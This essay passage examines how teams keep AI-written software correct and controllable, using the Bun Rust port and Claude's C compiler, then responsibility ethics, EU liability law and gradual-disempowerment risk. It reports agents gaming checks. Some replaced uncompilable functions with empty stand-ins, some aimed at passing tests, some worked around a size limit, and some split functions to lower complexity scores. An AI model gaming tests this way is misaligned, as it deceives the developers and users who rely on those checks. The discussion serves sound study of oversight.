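Sumner had an unusually good test suite for Bun. It contains over a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript rather than Zig, it could test the Rust version unchanged. Sumner verified by hand that no test was skipped or deleted. This was sensible because agents he had told to get the code to compile had at one point replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins.

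A program can pass its tests and still be weak outside them. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who has built widely used compilers, reviews the compiler's public code. He considers it a real milestone, comparable to a good student team's textbook implementation. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build general solutions, and he thinks the compiler won't generalise well beyond its test suite. Carlini reports a 99% pass rate on most suites but says the compiler fails on some real projects. These findings are compatible, because if a project relied on 100 behaviours and each had an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 37% of the time.

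In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, makes a similar objection to the Bun port, asking why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything. Kelley has an interest in the matter, since Bun had been a prominent user of Zig and the relationship ended badly. He is right that the suite was incomplete, because the new version fixes 128 bugs that the old one still had. But a translation has an easier standard to meet than a new program, since users already live with the old bugs and the main danger is new ones.

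Sumner lists 19 new faults, all since repaired. The list includes only faults that somebody has noticed, so there may be others. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust omits from release versions, so the program worked for developers and failed for users.

Prisma, a company that runs the Rust version in production, found that the port helped and that its code was easier to contribute to. But the company wrote that someone still has to review the translated code and rework parts of it in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

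### Programs with no earlier version to match

Some checks need no reference to compare against, because they detect behaviour that is always wrong. After the merge, Bun's developers set up software that continuously feeds random input to its parsers to find failures. About 100 billion runs have led to around 15 pull requests. Memory leaks are also always wrong. When Sumner's team built the same small project 2,000 times in one process, the old version's memory use reached 6,745 megabytes, while the new version's levelled off at 609 megabytes. Neither check can show that a program does what its users want.

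Lopopolo's team had no earlier program to copy and relied heavily on rules about structure. Each business area of the product consists of six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. This rule permits at most 15 of the 30 possible one-way connections between layers and makes loops impossible. Custom linters, programs that inspect code automatically, enforce it along with naming conventions and limits on file size. Their error messages include repair instructions for the agent that broke the rule.

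Once the linter exists, applying a rule like this to every change takes almost no effort. The larger burden is settling the structure early, which Lopopolo says companies usually postpone until they have hundreds of engineers. A linter also can't check whether the structure suits the product, or detect that two agents have written the same function twice in the right layer. The team reports that the rules let it move fast without decay, but it did not build a second product without them for comparison, so nobody knows how much they contributed.

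Rules did not prevent all decline. Codex copies patterns already in the code, including poor ones, and the engineers at first spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up, but couldn't keep pace. They then wrote their preferences into the repository as mechanical rules. Background agents now regularly search for violations and propose repairs, most of which an engineer can review in under a minute. In terms of the stock model, the team now removes flaws faster as well as adding them faster. But the faster removal is possible only for flaws that somebody has described in a rule, and the cleanup agents are the same product that wrote the code.

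The result has held together through five months and an internal launch, but Lopopolo says it is still unknown how the architecture will fare over years. Because the product is internal, outsiders can't inspect its code as Lattner inspected the compiler's.

The agents also had a kind of reference for the compiler's structure. Lattner found that the first major commit already laid out a classic compiler design, and that the agents had clearly learned from GCC and LLVM, another established compiler. For decades, textbooks have described how to divide a compiler into parts. A team building a new sort of program has no GCC to compare with and no standard design to follow, so it must decide for itself what counts as correct.

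*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) proposes writing that decision down first. People would maintain a machine-readable specification that covers functions, quality limits, security rules and architecture, and accept only code that passes automatic checks against it. The paper is a single-author preprint with no new experiment. It cites one result of 73% fewer security defects when agents work under written security rules, and acknowledges that some of its evidence has not been replicated. For a simple program, writing and maintaining the specification takes more work than it saves.

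### Totals that may not get worse

A budget sets a fixed limit for the whole program, such as the 200-millisecond limit on loading the web page in an earlier example. A ratchet records the best value a measure has reached and rejects any change that makes it worse. Both can catch slow growth that no reviewer would object to.

The part of Linux that starts an ordinary PC has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced correct instructions for it, but they took up more than 60 kilobytes. The agents never managed to shrink them, so they called GCC for that part. The oversized version would have passed a test of behaviour alone, so the size limit exposed a weakness, although the agents worked around it without fixing it.

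Ratchets are hard to apply to measures that vary by chance. If a page's true load time never changes but each measurement differs slightly, the record after 100 merges is the fastest of 100 measurements, and the next measurement has a 100 in 101 chance of being slower. The ratchet would block almost every harmless change. Allowing a tolerance, such as 5 milliseconds above the record, solves this. The total slowdown is then limited to 5 milliseconds, whereas an alarm that compares each version with the one before would allow 5 milliseconds for each change.

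Measures that a program can count exactly, such as complexity, need no tolerance. However, Chapados and colleagues found that agents can lower a complexity score just by splitting functions. A strict ratchet on total complexity would also block most new features, because a program that does more usually contains more decisions. A limit on complexity per feature would be fairer, but somebody would have to define what counts as a feature. None of the three builders reports using a ratchet on a total, so their accounts contain no evidence of how well one works.

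### Guarantees that a compiler can check

A proof covers every input, unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried. Full proofs of large programs are rare because someone has to state formally what the program should do. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, the proof guarantees only the statement that the computer checked. Some programming languages offer a narrower guarantee without extra work. The compiler for ordinary Rust code, called safe Rust, rejects any program that might use a piece of memory after releasing it or release it twice. Such mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes, and avoiding them was the main reason for the port.

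If every function is safe, any number of agents can add calls between them in any order, and the whole program remains free of these faults. A handwritten contract gives the same guarantee only if its writers have thought of every assumption.

Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler can't verify. Bun needs some of these blocks to work with components in other languages. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300. It also found functions that Bun had declared safe although their callers could trigger memory errors. These functions are a more serious problem than the number of unsafe blocks, because callers rely on the declaration and the compiler won't warn them. In July, Sumner said there were about 13,000 unsafe markers,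 so most of the replacement work remained.

The port therefore provides part of the intended guarantee. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and reviewers can concentrate on those lines and the functions around them, whereas the Zig version had no marker to search for. The guarantee also doesn't cover other faults, such as the limit of 270,272 file names, which was a mistake in legal code.

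### Releasing in stages and merging more slowly

Releasing a program gradually tests it on real work before everyone depends on it. Bun's Rust version went into the main codebase on 14 May. Claude Code adopted it on 17 June, and other users could try a preview version. The stable release followed in the summer, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Willison also found traces of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's report that it was running on many machines and hardly anyone noticed.

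Releasing a change to some users first delays it for everyone else and exposes the early users to its faults. They also use only part of a program. Claude Code's users all run the same application on top of Bun, so their experience is good evidence about the Bun functions that application uses and weak evidence about the rest. Faults that take a long time to appear, such as the one behind Microsoft's email outage, would still get through.

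The old Zig version remained the stable release throughout, so users could return to it. This protection weakens as users start to depend on features found only in the new version.

A team can also limit how many changes it merges. The limit does not depend on what a change contains, but it gives people time to understand and repair the program. In the stock model, a team that can repair 12 flaws a month and lets a flaw through in 0.5% of changes can merge 2,400 changes a month before its backlog of flaws grows. Slower merging also leaves fewer pairs of changes that can conflict.

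Lopopolo's team did the opposite. It merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day with few checks that could block a merge, and often handled tests that failed unpredictably by rerunning them later. If each change had taken 60 minutes of attention, the average at Google, review alone would have filled nearly half of each engineer's day. The team argues that corrections take little effort when agents make them, while waiting wastes a lot of time. That holds for faults that somebody notices soon, but not for a leaked customer record or a design that hundreds of later changes have copied. Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible where fewer changes arrive. No account compares the same project with and without a limit.

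### Recording which tool wrote what

Labeling each commit with the model that wrote it makes other checks possible. A company that learns that one model tends to omit a permission check can search everything that model wrote. Labeling takes almost no effort when the tool does it automatically. In the repository of the C compiler, Liu and colleagues counted 3,957 commits by Claude, which added nearly 500,000 lines. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, so the agents must have rewritten much of their work or added a lot of material besides the compiler.

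In ordinary projects, labels miss much of the AI-written code. They also rarely record the model version or the instructions, although either could explain why a flaw keeps returning. There is no evidence yet that projects with better labels have fewer faults.

### Rules for contributors to open-source projects

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, so they can't tell contributors which tools or tests to use on their own computers, but they can set conditions for what they accept.

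In early 2026, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allowed AI-assisted changes only if a person added a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. AI agents were forbidden to add this line. The person who signed had to review the code and take full responsibility for it, and was also expected to name the AI tool in a separate line. These rules gave maintainers someone to question and a record to search. They did not limit how many changes a person could send, and each signature covered a single change.

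Zig bans the use of LLMs in pull requests, bug reports and comments, even for translation. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, quoted by Willison, says that Zig's maintainers review newcomers' imperfect work mainly to find and train people who will become trusted contributors. A perfect patch from an LLM takes the same review time but trains nobody. The argument concerns the whole project over many years, since future maintainers are the people who will know why the program is built as it is. Willison adds that a maintainer who wants an LLM's solution could ask an LLM directly.

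The ban has drawbacks. It shuts out people who need an LLM to write English, though they may write in their own language instead. Zig also cannot reliably detect unlabelled AI code, so the ban depends largely on contributors' honesty. The ban may also turn away good work. Before the port, Bun's team had changed its own copy of Zig to compile Bun four times as fast, and said it would not offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig developer replied that the project would have declined the patch anyway, because Zig had long planned the same feature and it affects the language itself.

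## Responsibility and human control when no single contribution is to blame

Suppose a hospital's monitoring program has to sound an alarm within ten seconds of a patient's heart stopping, and takes four seconds when it is new. Over three years, a hundred useful changes each add a tenth of a second, and a different person approves each one. The alarm now takes 14 seconds, and a patient dies during the delay. If any single change had been left out, the alarm would still have taken 13.9 seconds, so each approver can plausibly claim that their change did not cause the death.

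Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group. He preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

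### Who should have known

Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* how these tests work inside an organisation. An act is ordinarily a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and no single approval meets that test here. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Any 61 of the hundred changes would have been just enough to break the ten-second limit, so if only those 61 had been made, each would have been necessary. On this reading, all hundred approvers helped to cause the delay.

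Thompson gives a reason to reject an approver's possible excuse that somebody else would have approved the change anyway. If this excuse worked for one person, it would work for each of the others, and nobody would be responsible.

Helping to cause a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Ignorance excuses people unless it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be negligent without foreseeing the particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An approver who saw one change that added a tenth of a second had little reason to think about the alarm's time limit, but a manager who knew that the team was merging hundreds of changes and that no test timed the whole alarm had good reason to.

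Even after everyone has taken a fair share of the blame, the shares may not add up to the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that other philosophers conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The exposed customer records in the earlier example look like a fragmented case, because one reviewer accepted a page without a password and another let outsiders onto the network. The slow alarm is closer to a void if nobody had the job of watching the total.

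Thompson would appoint overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and recommend changes. If they neglected this, they would be to blame even if many other people contributed to the eventual disaster. They need to be independent but also know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends on the inside. In a software team, the person who best understands why an alarm is slow may also be under pressure to add the next feature.

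### Harms too small to notice

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current for every victim. No victim can feel the difference from one press, but after a thousand presses they are all in severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, asked a similar question about the many people who allegedly suffered slight, imperceptible harm from the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters.

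Parfit's principle covers people who know that their acts will together cause harm and who expect enough others to act the same way. It does not condemn the hospital's approvers, who knew neither and whose changes were also useful. If the team had displayed the current alarm time beside every proposed change, anyone who approved one after the limit had passed would have known that the alarm time was already too long. A company could therefore keep its approvers innocent under Parfit's principle by never measuring the total. Thompson's rule about negligent ignorance would then put the blame on whoever should have arranged the measurement.

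Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny risks that people take many times. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten days would be 63%. Approving code often resembles this case more than the torturers' case, because most changes are harmless but a few do a lot of harm.

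Parfit later changed his mind about sets of acts. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences.

An approver's decision can matter on that view too. Someone who knows that the team will merge a hundred changes, but not how many it has already merged, has a one in a hundred chance of approving the change that breaks the limit. If breaking it will kill someone, the expected harm of approving is a hundredth of a death, which outweighs the benefit of most small features. But if the approver knows that the alarm is already too slow, this calculation gives a much weaker reason to refuse a change that adds another tenth of a second, while the 1984 argument still applies in full.

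### Laws that put the duty on whoever ships the whole

A legislature can avoid dividing the blame among contributors by making one company liable for the finished product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does this for harm to individuals and counts software as a product. A product is defective if, as a whole, it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The patient's family would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not which of the hundred changes was at fault or that anybody was careless.

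If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product is defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software updates under its control, so it would still be liable for an alarm that became slower over three years of updates. It can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this would be a poor defence for a slowdown that anyone could measure with a stopwatch.

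The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) adds security duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. Manufacturers must assess the security risks of the whole product and keep the assessment up to date for as long as they support the product, usually at least five years. They must also take care when they build in other people's components, including free open-source ones. The act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for.

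| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | To products first sold or used from 9 December 2026 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Consequence for the manufacturer | Compensation to injured people | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What it leaves out | Business losses, and open-source software from outside commercial activity | Software that nobody supplies commercially |

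In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the directive's starting date one day earlier. The original text covered products sold after 9 December 2026, and the old directive of 1985 continued to cover those sold before that date, so neither covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. The directive now covers products sold "after 8 December 2026".

Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Spain was still at an early stage. Germany published its law that month. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as software providers. That might include an AI company's records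 of how its agent wrote a piece of code, although the company could refuse to reveal trade secrets.

The company that makes the coding agent is harder to hold liable. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but doesn't treat bare source code as a product. Courts have not yet decided whether code that an agent writes for a customer counts as a component that the AI company made.

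The compensation rules cover death, injury, damage to property that people do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A firm that lost a day's business in Microsoft's email outage could claim nothing under them. The rules also do not cover the cost of maintaining a program that has become hard to change.

Gradual change may also let companies avoid parts of both laws. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on sale, and the period restarts only if somebody makes a "substantial modification" to it. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to products that were on sale before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. A company could rewrite an entire program through thousands of small updates without ever making a substantial one. A court could prevent this by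 treating a new release as a new product, or by comparing the current program with the first version.

Neither law makes anyone responsible for a flaw that one AI model has repeated in many companies' programs. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities may jointly assess how much the EU depends on particular software components, using manufacturers' lists of what their products contain. Such an assessment could show that a thousand products use the same library, but not that the same model had written similar code in a thousand separate programs.

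### Whether accumulation alone can cost people control

A company can pay for every harm its program causes and still be unable to change the program safely. Some researchers think a similar loss of control across a whole society could end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of risk. Decisive risk is the conventional picture, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden, overwhelming event. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, that build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the smaller disruptions as weakening a system's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe, as the patient's heart stopping did in the hospital case.

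Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any single transformative advance in AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system is hostile.

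For a shared system such as a codebase, a similar argument has three premises:

1. People come to depend on a structure that they do not understand.
2. Replacing the structure becomes more expensive as it grows.
3. Nobody is in a position to reverse the whole.

If all three are true, people can lose control of the structure without any AI system trying to take it from them.

People already depend on many systems that nobody fully understands, such as power grids and operating systems. People keep control of them because different people understand different parts and can learn the rest when something goes wrong. Microsoft's engineers did not know their July fix had a defect, but they traced it within days of the outage.

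That arrangement depends on enough people understanding each part. Suppose three people understand each part of a program, 15% of the staff leave every year, and nobody passes on what they know. After five years, about 17% of the parts have nobody left who understands them. If only one person understood each part, the figure would be 56%. A program that agents write and one person reviews starts closer to the one-person case, or in a worse position if the reviewer only skimmed the code.

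An AI system can explain unfamiliar code in minutes, which makes lost knowledge easier to recover, but only if the code or other records contain it. If nobody wrote down why an alarm must sound within ten seconds, the AI system can't recover the reason by explaining the code. An explanation from a model similar to the one that wrote the code may also repeat that model's mistake.

AI can reduce the work of writing a new shared system while increasing the total work of replacing the old one. Suppose a company needs 1,000 days of work to write a new payment system, and another ten days to switch over and retest each program that connects to it. With 50 connected programs, the replacement takes 1,500 days. If AI cuts the writing to 100 days, the total falls to 600. But if the number of connected programs has meanwhile grown to 300 because code is easier to write, the total is 3,100 days, about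 twice the original. AI can help with the switching too, but tests with banks and suppliers also take up those organizations' time.

Fast rewrites such as the port of Bun are good evidence that writing a replacement now takes much less work, at least when a working original and a large test suite define what the new program must do. They are weaker evidence that people keep control, because the team may understand the replacement no better than the original. The team can replace the program again, but each replacement reliably preserves only the behaviour that somebody has specified or tested. The team therefore controls what its tests cover, but may not know what else the program does.

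Whether anyone can reverse the cumulative effect depends on who owns the shared system. A company can stop merging changes to its own codebase, restore an old version or pay for a rewrite, so the third premise is usually false for the software that most of the evidence covers. It is more plausible for the scientific literature. A journal can retract its own paper, but nobody can remove a false claim from all the papers that repeat it and all the models trained on them. Each participant decides only about their own part, like the travellers in Kahn's railway example.

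Even when a system has an owner, competition can keep the owner from reversing the accumulation. A company that stops adding features for a year to rebuild its program may lose customers to rivals that keep adding them, and may not survive. Rules that apply to every company reduce this problem because rivals face the same burden, but only for the harms the rules cover.

Even if all three premises are true, the loss of control need not be catastrophic. Nobody can reverse English spelling, which is hard to learn and would be expensive to replace, but people manage with it. For a catastrophe, the structure would also have to become seriously harmful while people were unable to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how that could happen with their claim about institutions that no longer need people. The experiments on code don't test this claim, because it concerns power in a society,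 not the condition of a program.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts of gradual risk for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If mounting damage led voters, customers or governments to restrict AI, the process might stop well before any threshold. Gradual harms leave more time for such a response than a sudden takeover would. But people respond to harms they can see, and neither the defect in Microsoft's July fix nor the slow alarm gave users an obvious warning until the day it mattered.

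An organisation could check whether it still controls its system by replacing one important part each year and recording how long the work took and how many people could explain the result. If the time rises from year to year, or the number of people falls, the organisation is losing control of that part even if every change to it has passed review.
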